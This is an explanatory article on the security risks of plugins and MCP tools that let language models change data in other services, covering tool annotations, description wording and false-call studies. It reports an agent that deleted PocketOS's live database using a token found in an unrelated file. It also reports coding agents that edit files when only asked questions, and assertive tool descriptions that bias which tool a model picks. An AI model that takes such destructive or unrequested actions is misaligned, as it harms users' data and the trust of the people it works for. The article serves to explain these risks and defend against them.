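# Security risks of unreleased and untested plugins that let a language model read from and write to other services

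## What a plugin is and how a model comes to call one

A plugin is a package that lets a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, use another service, for example to search an airline's flights, read a calendar or post a message. Each operation the model can request is called a tool. A read tool only returns information, while a write tool changes something outside the conversation, which is called a side effect. The model chooses tools by reading short descriptions of them, so a careless description of a tool that deletes or sends things can lead the model to delete or send the wrong thing. Developers normally find such faults in testing, so the security problem arises when people can use a plugin before that testing is finished.

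### Wrapping an API

Most online services already let other programs use them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the service accepts and answers. A to-do service might accept one request that returns all of a user's items, another that stores a new item, and another that erases an item by its number. Instead of using a screen and buttons, a program sends a request in exactly the form the service expects, and the service carries it out.

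Wrapping an API means adding a layer that suits a different kind of caller. A plugin's caller is a language model, so much of the layer is text: names, explanations in English, and lists of inputs. The code underneath may be years old. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the March 2023 announcement that opened ChatGPT to outside services, let developers build a new API, use an existing one, or write a wrapper specifically for language models. Using an existing API takes little work, but developers can easily overlook that its requests were designed for human users. A company may have built its delete request for its own app, where a person had to find the item and press a button. Once the request is wrapped, a model can send it without anyone pressing a button.

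The model cannot send the request itself. As OpenAI put it, all that a language model can do out of the box is "emit text". Another process has to carry out any instructions in that text, and without one, the user has to do it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes users becoming the model's "hands", opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email one step at a time, while the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. A host, such as ChatGPT, takes over this work. It is the application that runs the model, supplies it with tools and carries out its calls.

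### The to-do manager

OpenAI's announcement illustrated the format with the manifest of a plugin for managing to-do lists. A manifest is a short file of labelled fields that describes the plugin to the host. Four of the ten fields in this one affect what the model does.

The first, `name_for_model`, is the name the model uses for the plugin, here `todo_manager`. OpenAI's documentation, as a developer quoted it in the forum thread *Difference between description for model and the openapi info plugin*, allowed only letters and numbers in this name, but OpenAI's own example contains an underscore.

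The `description_for_model` field contains the description written for the model, "An app for managing a user's TODOs". People browsing for plugins see a separate description, "Manages your TODOs!". The two are similar here, but the format doesn't require them to match, and a user who reads the human version hasn't seen the one the model uses.

The `api` field gives the address of a second file, an OpenAPI specification, which defines the tools. The specification lists, in a standard format, every request the API accepts and the inputs each one needs.

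The last field, `auth`, specifies how callers prove who they are. In the example its value is `none`, so the API accepts calls without proof of identity. That is fine for a demonstration but strange for a real to-do list, because a service that cannot distinguish between callers has no good way to keep their items separate. A developer's to-do plugin on GitHub, *ChatGPT Plugin for managing a TODO list*, uses a secret token instead, but another setting indicates that the individual user is not authenticated.

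The announcement includes the manifest but not the file that `api` points to, so the three tools in the table below are invented additions to OpenAI's example that give the plugin something to do.

| Tool | Tool description | Input | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_todos` | Returns the items on the user's to-do list. | None | None |
| `add_todo` | Adds an item to the user's to-do list. | The item's text | Stores a new item |
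| `delete_todo` | Removes an item from the user's to-do list. | The item's number | Erases the item |

These operations are common. The GitHub plugin also offers viewing, adding and removing. As of 2026, the commercial to-do service Todoist has an official ChatGPT plugin that can read, create and update tasks in a customer's account.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected the to-do manager and types that she has bought the milk, so it can come off her list.

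Before the model writes a reply, the host puts the tool descriptions into the model's context, which is all the text it works from. The user normally does not see these descriptions. In 2023 the host added a compact description of the plugin, with its endpoints (the individual requests its API accepts) and some examples, in a message invisible to users, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*. Current practice is much the same. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that the definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. They take up room there and cost money like any other text, and the guide suggests shorter descriptions to developers who run out of space.

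The model then writes a structured request instead of a sentence. It doesn't have the milk item's number yet, so it first requests `list_todos`, with no inputs. This request is only text in a form that the host's software can recognise, so nothing has happened at the to-do service yet.

The host picks it up and sends the matching request to the wrapped API, which looks up the list and returns two items: number 4, "Buy milk", and number 7, "Buy milk powder for Anna". The host adds this result to the context and runs the model again. Now the model has a number to work with, and it writes a second request:

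```json
{"name": "delete_todo", "arguments": {"item": 4}}
```

The host sends the call, the service erases item 4 and returns a confirmation, and the host adds the confirmation to the context. On its third run, the model writes an ordinary sentence telling the user that the milk is off her list. Answering her one message took two calls and three runs of the model, but she sees only the final sentence unless the host displays the calls.

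By default, the model determines whether to make no calls, one or several in a single turn, according to OpenAI's guide, though a developer can force a call, forbid calls or restrict the model to some of the tools. The guide also recommends a strict mode, which makes the inputs the model sends to a tool conform to the declared format. This helps prevent malformed requests, which can fail in confusing ways. But strict mode checks only the format, so a request to delete item 7 instead of item 4 would pass and erase Anna's milk powder.

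The service can't catch the mistake either. In *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, a commentary on the 2023 format, Rickard points out that a plugin is just an API server with a specification, has no information about the model, and handles no natural language. The to-do service receives a valid instruction to erase item 7, but not the user's sentence about milk. Only the model, or the user if the host asks, can judge whether the call fits the request.

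Much of the industry now runs this sequence over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The standard's section on calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), specifies that the host's software sends a `tools/list` request to get a list of a server's tools and a `tools/call` request to use one. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's words.

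Two smaller provisions of the standard matter for safety. A server's list of tools may change after a user connects to it. And when a call fails, for example because an input was out of range, the standard recommends passing the error text back to the model so that it can correct the input and try again. This is usually helpful, but if a `delete_todo` call fails because its number matches no item, the model may immediately call the tool again with a number that does.

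### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP, and back to the word "plugin"

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023, with twelve outside partners, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. It also hosted two of its own plugins, a web browser and a code interpreter, and began admitting users and developers from a waiting list. Building a plugin was not hard. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) published an account of a working plugin that answered questions using his own data-publishing software.

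The format lasted about a year. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024 and ended the existing ones on April 9. Its stated reason, as KnowTechie quoted it, was the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that few developers and users had adopted plugins, partly because writing an OpenAPI specification took programming skill and partly because the format could not express longer procedures.

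Even so, Li and colleagues rate the 2023 design as the safest of the three generations they compare. Its code ran on the provider's servers rather than the user's machine, the model could request only the operations in the specification, and every plugin was reviewed before it entered the store. The rating is reasonable, but the review didn't protect people who used a plugin before it reached the store. Limiting the model to declared operations also offers less protection when one of them, such as `delete_todo`, can delete a user's data.

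Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP on November 25, 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) said that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty services could take five hundred separate integrations, but with a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once. The resulting system is looser, because MCP servers can run on the user's own computer with the user's own access and, as Li and colleagues note, the protocol came with no mandatory review. In October 2025, Anthropic added Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model loads when they seem relevant to the task.

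OpenAI then brought back the word "plugin" for a combination of the two. On March 26, 2026 it announced plugins for Codex, its coding agent. Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex plugins to streamline developer workflows* describes them as single installable units that bundle skills, MCP configuration and app integrations. They worked only in Codex at first, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. In July OpenAI also renamed ChatGPT's app directory "Plugins", according to *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins* by the software vendor Alpic. A vendor-neutral package format, Agent Plugins, followed in August.

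OpenAI's *Package your plugin* describes the new format, in which a file named `plugin.json` gives the plugin's name, version and description, a `skills` folder holds any written instructions, and a file named `mcp.json` gives the address of each remote MCP server. If someone rebuilt the to-do manager this way, `mcp.json` would take over the role of the old `api` and `auth` fields. None of these files would contain the descriptions of the three tools, because the server supplies them when the host requests its list of tools. Someone who inspected only the package would therefore not see the text on which the model bases its calls.

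Some of the new plugins contain only skills and connect to no service, so they have no wrapped API to misuse. The rest work in the same basic way as plugins did in 2023. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, says that ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request.

### When an unfinished plugin becomes dangerous

A week before release, the to-do manager might have a working delete tool, and someone outside the development team might already have found a way to install the plugin. But if nobody has tested the tool descriptions against the odd things that people type, nobody knows whether "I'm done with the dentist" will lead the model to delete an appointment reminder that the user meant to keep.

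The plugin can act, its description is untested, and someone can list, install or call it before release, whether or not its makers intended that. Each of these conditions makes the others worse. Without `delete_todo`, a misread sentence would produce a useless answer but leave the list intact. With a well-tested description, early access would mainly breach confidentiality and spoil the surprise of the release. If only the developers could reach the plugin, its faults would damage only test data.

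The last condition can be met even when a plugin is unreleased. In March 2023, more than 80 unreleased ChatGPT plugins came to light. Developers need some early access because a plugin has to be connected to a host before anyone can find out how a model uses it. Under OpenAI's current packaging instructions, a developer can install a plugin from a personal list or a shared code repository, and an administrator can publish it to an organisation's workspace, without listing it in the public directory. New workspace plugins start out private, and the OpenAI help page advises creators to test any actions that make changes before sharing the plugin with colleagues, but leaves the decision to them.

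## Why a plugin that can act is riskier than one that returns data

An error by a read tool usually produces a wrong answer but leaves the user's data unchanged. If a user asks her to-do manager what she still has to buy and the model leaves out the milk powder, her list is still intact at the service, where she can check it. With a write tool, the change has already happened by the time she reads about it, and the model's report may also be wrong. A model that has erased item 7 instead of item 4 can still report that the milk powder is off her list, which gives her no reason to check.

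A plugin that can act is riskier than one that returns data, even when the same model uses both. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. A model that misreads one request in a thousand will do so with either kind of plugin, but the harm from each mistake depends on what the host does with the model's output.

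Read tools still carry some risk. People act on wrong answers without checking them, and planted text can make a model leak what it has read. A reading error can also lead to a harmful write. If the model misreads the item numbers that `list_todos` returns, it will erase the wrong item even though the delete tool works correctly.

### Undoing a wrong call

Some mistaken writes do little harm because the user can easily reverse them. If the model calls `add_todo` when the user was only thinking aloud, she can delete the extra item in a few seconds.

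A wrong `delete_todo` call is hard to reverse if the service keeps no copy, because the user has to remember the item and type it in again. She can probably do that for a single item, such as milk powder. If she asked the model to clear out old items and it erased forty, she would restore some and forget others.

If the to-do manager had a fourth tool, `email_list`, that sent the list to an email address, its effects could be irreversible. No later call could undo the disclosure once the message reached the wrong person's inbox.

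A tool's name is a poor guide to how easily its action can be reversed. If the service kept deleted items in a bin for 30 days, the same `delete_todo` call would become easy to reverse, with no change to the tool description. Even then, someone would have to notice the loss within 30 days. A missing dentist reminder is easy to overlook because the user may have been relying on it to remember the appointment. Restoring the reminder after the appointment time would be too late to keep the user from missing it.

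Repeated calls can add to the damage. Engineers call a request idempotent if sending it again has no further effect. `add_todo` is not idempotent, so if the service's confirmation gets lost and the host tries again, the user ends up with two identical items. Deleting item 4 twice is harmless as long as item numbers are permanent. But if the service renumbers the list after each deletion, the second call deletes the item that has moved into position 4.

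### The line OpenAI drew in 2023

OpenAI treated reading and acting differently when it announced ChatGPT plugins. It limited its own web browsing plugin to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and so excluded "transactional" operations such as submitting a form. OpenAI said this reduced some kinds of risk without eliminating them. It also published the code of a retrieval plugin, which searched a person's or organisation's documents. According to the company, this plugin had no external effects, so the main risks were privacy and whether the developer had the right to share the documents. The code interpreter could run programs, but only in a closed environment with no internet access.

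Third-party plugins could do more than return data. OpenAI said they could let a model perform "safe, constrained actions" at the user's explicit request, such as booking a flight or ordering food. It also acknowledged that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions. Testers it had asked to attack the system found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails.

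OpenAI put the tightest technical limits on the plugins it had built itself, while outside developers chose which requests their own plugins would offer. The example manifest had no field to show whether a plugin could change anything. The best clue was the type of each request, such as GET or DELETE, given in the OpenAPI specification, but this is less reliable than it looks.

### Why a GET request can still delete something

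Browsers and most online APIs use HTTP, a protocol in which every request has a method. GET asks for a copy of something, POST submits data, and DELETE asks the server to remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the caller neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe in this sense, but DELETE is not.

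The definition concerns what the caller asks for. A server may still log the visit or update its statistics, as MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains, and nobody holds the caller responsible for that. But the server's programmer decides what its code does with a GET request, and the protocol doesn't prevent them from making it delete a page.

ImperialViolet's *I don't usually comment o...* (2005), a blog post by a Google employee, describes an early wiki-like website whose programmers had put a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. Google's crawler, which discovers pages by following links, followed these too and wiped out the site. The owner emailed Google to ask for his website back, and the employee believed that colleagues had recovered it from the crawler's copies.

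In May 2005 the same thing happened to people logged in to private accounts. Google had just released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. The software company 37signals soon heard from customers that their pages in Backpack, its new personal organiser, were disappearing. The company's blog post *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005) traced the losses to the accelerator, which was in effect clicking every link on the page, including the ones for deleting things. The accelerator also skipped the "Are you sure?" boxes, because these were scripts that ran only when a person clicked. One reader commented that passwords were no protection, since the program had access to whatever the logged-in user could see.

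Google had tried to prevent this. In *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005), Marissa Mayer, a Google director, said that the accelerator ignored links with a question mark in a certain position because Google assumed that links that performed a function would have one. She accepted that the assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links, but said that many sites did not follow the standard.

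Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that the HTTP standard of the time stated only that GET "SHOULD NOT" be used to take actions, which in internet standards is weaker than a prohibition. In the discussion on the 37signals blog, David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had considered a login page a good enough reason to make an exception, because until then only humans had got past it.

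A model restricted to GET requests is in much the same position as the accelerator. Its requests are harmless only if the programmers who built the service followed the convention. An old API that only its owner's app has ever called is a likely place to find exceptions, since nobody has had a reason to fix them.

Sometimes the HTTP method also does not distinguish reading from writing at all. Some services use GraphQL, a query language in which programs commonly send both lookups and deletions as POST requests to a single address. MCP likewise uses the same `tools/call` request whether the tool fetches a weather forecast or erases a file. The host therefore needs another way to tell reads from writes.

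### The three tool annotations

To address this, MCP added tool annotations in March 2025, which are labels that a server supplies along with a tool. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the current rules for its public directory, require developers to set three of these labels to true or false for every tool.

`readOnlyHint` is true for tools that only retrieve, calculate or preview something. It must be false for a tool that changes anything outside the conversation, which for OpenAI includes saving a file, queuing work and sending a message.

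`destructiveHint` separates the more dangerous write tools from the rest. It is true if a tool may delete, overwrite or cancel something, remove someone's access, or do something irreversible such as sending a payment. It can be false for a write tool only if the tool adds things without any of these effects.

`openWorldHint` indicates whether a tool deals with the public or an open-ended set of outside parties. It is true for a web search or a tool that can send data to any address. It can be false for a tool confined to one private account, even if another company hosts the account.

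Under these rules the to-do manager, with the extra email tool, would have the following labels.

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_todos` | true | false | false |
| `add_todo` | false | false | false |
| `delete_todo` | false | true | false |
| `email_list` | false | true | true |

`email_list` destroys nothing, but it counts as destructive because the user can't take the message back.

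Other tools are harder to label. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer posting as Hyunje_kim described an app submitted to OpenAI. One of its tools, labelled read-only, opened a session on the developer's server and then accepted further actions within it. OpenAI rejected the app because one or more annotations did not match the tools' behaviour, and the developer concluded that this tool was the problem.

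It is easy to mistake a tool that changes stored data for one that only reads it. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a `create_basket` tool, which opens a shopping basket and returns its identifier for use in later calls. The server keeps the basket after the connection ends, and calling the tool again creates another one, yet the shopper has bought nothing and would probably say that nothing has happened. Temporary state can also affect other people. One commenter in the 2005 discussion described systems where just opening a record for editing locked it for everyone else. OpenAI's guidelines now classify any tool that starts a stateful job or workflow as a write tool.

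OpenAI's definitions of the other two labels are less consistent. Under its guidelines, being able to undo an action does not by itself justify setting `destructiveHint` to false. *Define tools*, OpenAI's planning guide for the same developers, reserves the label for outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. A `delete_todo` tool that keeps deleted items in a bin for 30 days would be destructive under the guidelines but arguably not under the planning guide. Following the guidelines is safer because the bin helps only users who notice the loss.

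The planning guide also ties `openWorldHint` to tools that can affect public or external systems. That would exclude a web search, which the guidelines explicitly include. In the forum thread about the rejected app, someone writing as part of the review team agreed that the label "isn't super well-defined" and suggested also checking whether anyone other than the current user can see the effects.

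Some tools have no single correct set of labels. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a tool that runs whatever database command the model writes. The documented examples include deleting rows and dropping an entire dataset. Because a label applies to the tool and not to each call, the cautious choice is to mark it destructive. A host that warns about destructive tools will then interrupt harmless lookups too, and people who see a warning before every lookup may stop reading the warnings. OpenAI avoids this in its own directory by requiring a separate tool for each operation and forbidding general-purpose tools that would allow operations its reviewers had not seen.

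### What a host can conclude from a label

The people who make a tool write its annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers say that a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete the user's files. An annotation can also be wrong without malice, as the session tool shows. The developer of an unfinished plugin may have written the annotation for an earlier version of the code, and no reviewer has compared the two.

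The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines each field, adds that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use an annotation it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore such annotations. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each host decide how much weight to give them.

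A false label from an untrusted server is more dangerous when it is reassuring. If the server marks a destructive tool as read-only and the host skips its usual warning, the user can lose data. A harmless tool marked as destructive only makes the user read an unnecessary warning. A host can therefore show a warning based on any server's label, but it needs a reason to trust the server before skipping a warning because a tool is labeled read-only.

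By the same logic, if a server leaves out the labels, the host should assume by default that the tool can write, that its changes may be destructive and that it reaches the outside world. The maintainers report that many servers supply no annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. Most hosts also trust a server simply because the user installed it. Installation is weak evidence that a plugin can be trusted, especially an unreleased one that the user found through a shared link.

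OpenAI's directory adds an automated review that can flag a wrong label before publication. OpenAI also says that annotations don't grant permission or replace authorization checks. Annotations can therefore help decide when to warn someone, but they can't stop a call that should never happen.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's live database with one API request. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried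 to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

The agent needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program act for an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request for a volume that held live customer data. Crane said this took nine seconds.

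The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same request and matches Crane's account on the main facts. This is good evidence for those facts because the two companies were blaming each other's choices. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating tokens had not made the choice clear. Each is partly right. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wanted to limit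 which operations it could perform.

Why the agent requested the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible, but the model produced the explanation afterwards, and it may not reflect what led to the request.

Crane wrote before the outcome was known. Railway later recovered the data from its disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. The deletion was hard but not impossible to reverse. PocketOS could not have known this on the Saturday, and more than 30 hours after the request, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

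The agent called Railway's API directly rather than through a plugin, so no tool description or annotation played any part. The API would have treated a plugin's request the same way, however. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a program that sent `volumeDelete` to the API erased the volume at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Before that, a developer who wrapped `volumeDelete` in a plugin might have tried a deletion on the dashboard, seen the undo option and reasonably assumed that the plugin would offer it too. A test that checked only whether the volume was gone would not have revealed the mistake; the developer would have had to try to restore the volume.

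## How the tool description decides when a tool is called

A model that works through a plugin, unlike the agent at PocketOS, relies mostly on tool descriptions to decide what to call. A developer can change which requests lead to a call by editing one sentence of a description, without changing the code that the call runs.

### Choosing from the visible text

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, express the choice as a mathematical function. In their account a tool has four parts: a name, a description, a list of inputs, and an implementation, which is the code that does the work. The model sees everything except the implementation. If *q* is the user's request and *M* is the visible text of all the tools on offer, then

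*f*(*q*, *M*) = one of the tools, or none.

Wang and colleagues assume that the model picks the tool most likely to be right for the request, based on the visible text, and picks none if even the best candidate's probability falls below a threshold. This idealises real models, which can call several tools in one turn and have no threshold that a developer could look up or adjust. But the assumption does show that the model cannot take into account differences that are missing from the visible text. If one delete tool moves items to a bin and another erases them permanently, but their visible text is identical, the model has no basis for treating them differently.

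Changing a tool's description can change when a model calls it, even if the code stays the same. Suppose a user tells her to-do manager "I'm done with the dentist", and the description of `delete_todo` reads "Removes an item from the user's to-do list". The model has some reason to call the tool and some reason not to. If the developer adds "Use this when the user has finished with something", the request matches the description closely and a deletion becomes more likely. Adding "Use this only when the user asks to remove an item" instead should make a deletion less likely.

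Whether a model calls a tool also depends on the other tools in the list. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool with the same description. GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the later copy. A developer who tests a plugin alone may therefore see different behaviour from a user who has installed it alongside ten others.

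### False calls and missed calls

The model can miss a call, by not using a tool the request needs, or make a false call, by using a tool the request does not need. If it picks the wrong tool, it does both. For example, if a user says "Put 'cancel the gym' on my list" and the model deletes an existing item about the gym, it has missed a call to `add_todo` and made a false call to `delete_todo`.

For a read tool, a false call or a missed call usually does little harm. A false call to `list_todos` wastes a moment and some money, and a missed one leaves the user with a vague answer. A false call to `delete_todo` is worse than a missed one because it may delete an item permanently. If the call is missed, the item is still on the list and the user can ask again.

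A short calculation shows how sure the model ought to be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the call, *F* the harm of a false call and *D* the harm of a missed one. Calling the tool risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back risks *p* × *D*. Calling is the better choice only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If a wrong call and a missed call are about equally harmful, as they might be for `list_todos`, the model should call the tool whenever the user more likely than not wants it to. If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as having to ask again, the model should be more than 99% sure before deleting. Nobody gives the model values for the two harms, *F* and *D*. An instruction such as "only when the user explicitly asks" is a rough substitute for them, and a description that mentions no side effects leaves the model to guess whether it needs to be careful.

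Wording that discourages false calls also tends to cause missed ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on every kind of task, including hard ones where the model needed the tool. This may be acceptable for a tool that deletes things, but wording gives only rough control over which calls are prevented.

An agent can also fail to call a tool when clearly told to. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a tool that showed which files in a program depended on one another, and told it in the prompt to call the tool before editing anything. Claude Code never called the tool in 51 of 88 trials, including all 30 trials of the tasks for which Paipuru had mainly designed it. Since agents can ignore explicit instructions about tools, developers should not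 count on such an instruction to prevent a tool call.

### What better and worse descriptions do

Many published descriptions would give a model little help. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sources, extracted their tools' descriptions and code, and had gpt-4o-mini compare the two and sort the problems it found. This produced 18 kinds of fault in four categories: functionality (whether the text makes clear what the tool is for and when to call it), accuracy, completeness and conciseness.

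Repeated tool names were the most common fault, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the collection. Many developers had used generic names such as `read_file`, which cause problems when a user installs two servers that share one. In 2,972 cases the description gave no conditions for calling the tool, and in another 1,583 the conditions were confusing. Fewer descriptions, 773, left out side effects, but these are worrying because they concern tools that change something. These counts depend on a small model's reading of other people's code, so they are a better guide to which faults are common than to exact totals.

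The researchers then tested whether such faults affect a model's choices. For ten types of server, they kept the code fixed and generated descriptions that were good or poor under one heading at a time. They wrote 100 requests for each type, ranging from "Read file." to a detailed account of a problem on a live system with the full path of the file to read. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so the names could not influence the result, and started a new session for every request. The table gives the share of the 1,000 requests for which the model selected each version.

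| Heading | Selected when done well | Selected when done poorly | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

These rates measure how often the model selected each version, not how often it made an error, so the 11.6% does not mean that a description with poor functionality made the model wrong that much more often. The eight rates add up to about 89%, and each is low, probably because the versions competed for the same requests.

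The effect of functionality was largest, at 14.2 points, for the shortest requests. This makes sense, because a two-word request contains little information, so the model has to rely on the description for the rest. People often give assistants requests nearly this short, such as "I'm done with the dentist."

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing calendars or files. They rewrote one server's description in each group to fix its faults and left the other four alone. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests on average, and between 65% and 81% depending on the group. The baseline of 20% is the share each server would get if the model picked among the five at random. The model may have chosen the same server more or less often than that before the rewrite, so the gain due to the new text is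 uncertain. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain a share of at least 65% in every group.

Both experiments used only gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. Faghih and colleagues tested more models and found that changing a tool's description can make models favour it even if the description becomes no more informative. They offered each model two versions of a tool that differed only in the description. When one version had an added sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging the model to use it "whenever possible", GPT-4.1 used that version correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Across ten models, versions with similarly assertive sentences were used in 81.8% of cases and the originals in 7.3%. GPT-4.1 also favoured tools described as "actively maintained".

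An honest developer might write "whenever possible" because the model kept ignoring the tool during a trial. That would fix the missed calls the developer had noticed, but it could also cause unnoticed false calls. Neither study can be used to estimate how many, because every request in both suited the tools on offer. Measuring false calls requires negative prompts, which are requests that should not lead to any tool call.

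### How often models call tools they should not

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured how often models call tools that are irrelevant to the request. They used a part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, in which every tool offered is irrelevant. The leading models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, called one anyway 19.8% of the time on average. Open models did so 37.5% of the time.

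Those figures seem too high to anyone who has used an assistant with tools installed, partly because models call some irrelevant tools much more often than others. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, paired requests with tools at random and found that five small open models tried to call the tools at most 0.16% of the time. The researchers then tested tools that did the wrong job but whose inputs the request could fill. For example, a user might ask whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store when the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The tool needs a title and a region, and the request contains both. With tools like this, the same models made false calls 10.5% to 41.9% of the time, and up to 90.4% when the researchers added more inputs that the request could fill.

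To test whether the matching inputs caused the false calls, one input was replaced with another that the request did not supply. False calls fell by 58% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool-8B, although the tool was no less suitable than before. The models seemed to treat being able to fill in a tool's inputs as a reason to call it.

In the to-do manager, this could go wrong when a user says "Take Anna off my contacts". The request names something to remove and a list to remove it from. If the only removal tool is `delete_todo` and the to-do list contains "Buy milk powder for Anna", the model could call the tool and delete that item.

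The open models that Zeng and colleagues tested made far more false calls than Liu and colleagues' models did on random pairs, but the studies differed in their models, their questions and their way of counting. Liu and colleagues checked only whether a tool call was the model's most likely next output. Rates can also vary widely between models in the same study. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions while offering a related tool that could not help, such as a currency converter for a question about the euro's currency code. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 2.4% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26% and Llama 3.3 70B in 76%.

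Most of these tools only looked things up or calculated something. The best recent evidence on unwanted changes comes from coding agents, which can edit and delete files. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had another model play the user from there. In one of their tests, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent had no reason to change anything. GPT-5.6 Terra still changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one case, the simulated user asked why Kimi K3 had made a design choice and whether that choice would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files.

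A model also did this counting, and a human reviewer disagreed with it on three of the ten sessions checked. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the reviewer did not count as a real change. Excluding such edits could cut the totals by nearly half. But a user who only asked a question about a document might well object if the agent rewrote it.

The host makes a large difference to these results. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks in which it was easy to do too much, such as tidying a folder that held both rubbish and the only copy of some login details. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went beyond it in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in one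 host to 27.7% in another. The researchers chose scenarios in which cautious and careless agents would behave differently, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

Newer models may also be more careful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. A developer can't assume that a false-call rate from an older model or another host still holds.

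### Why a low false-call rate can still mean many unwanted calls

Even if a model rarely calls a tool when it isn't needed, the unwanted calls can add up, because most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with any particular tool. As an example with invented numbers, suppose users of a host send 1,000,000 requests while the to-do manager is installed, and 1% of them need `delete_todo`. If the model calls it for 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it makes 990 unwanted calls.

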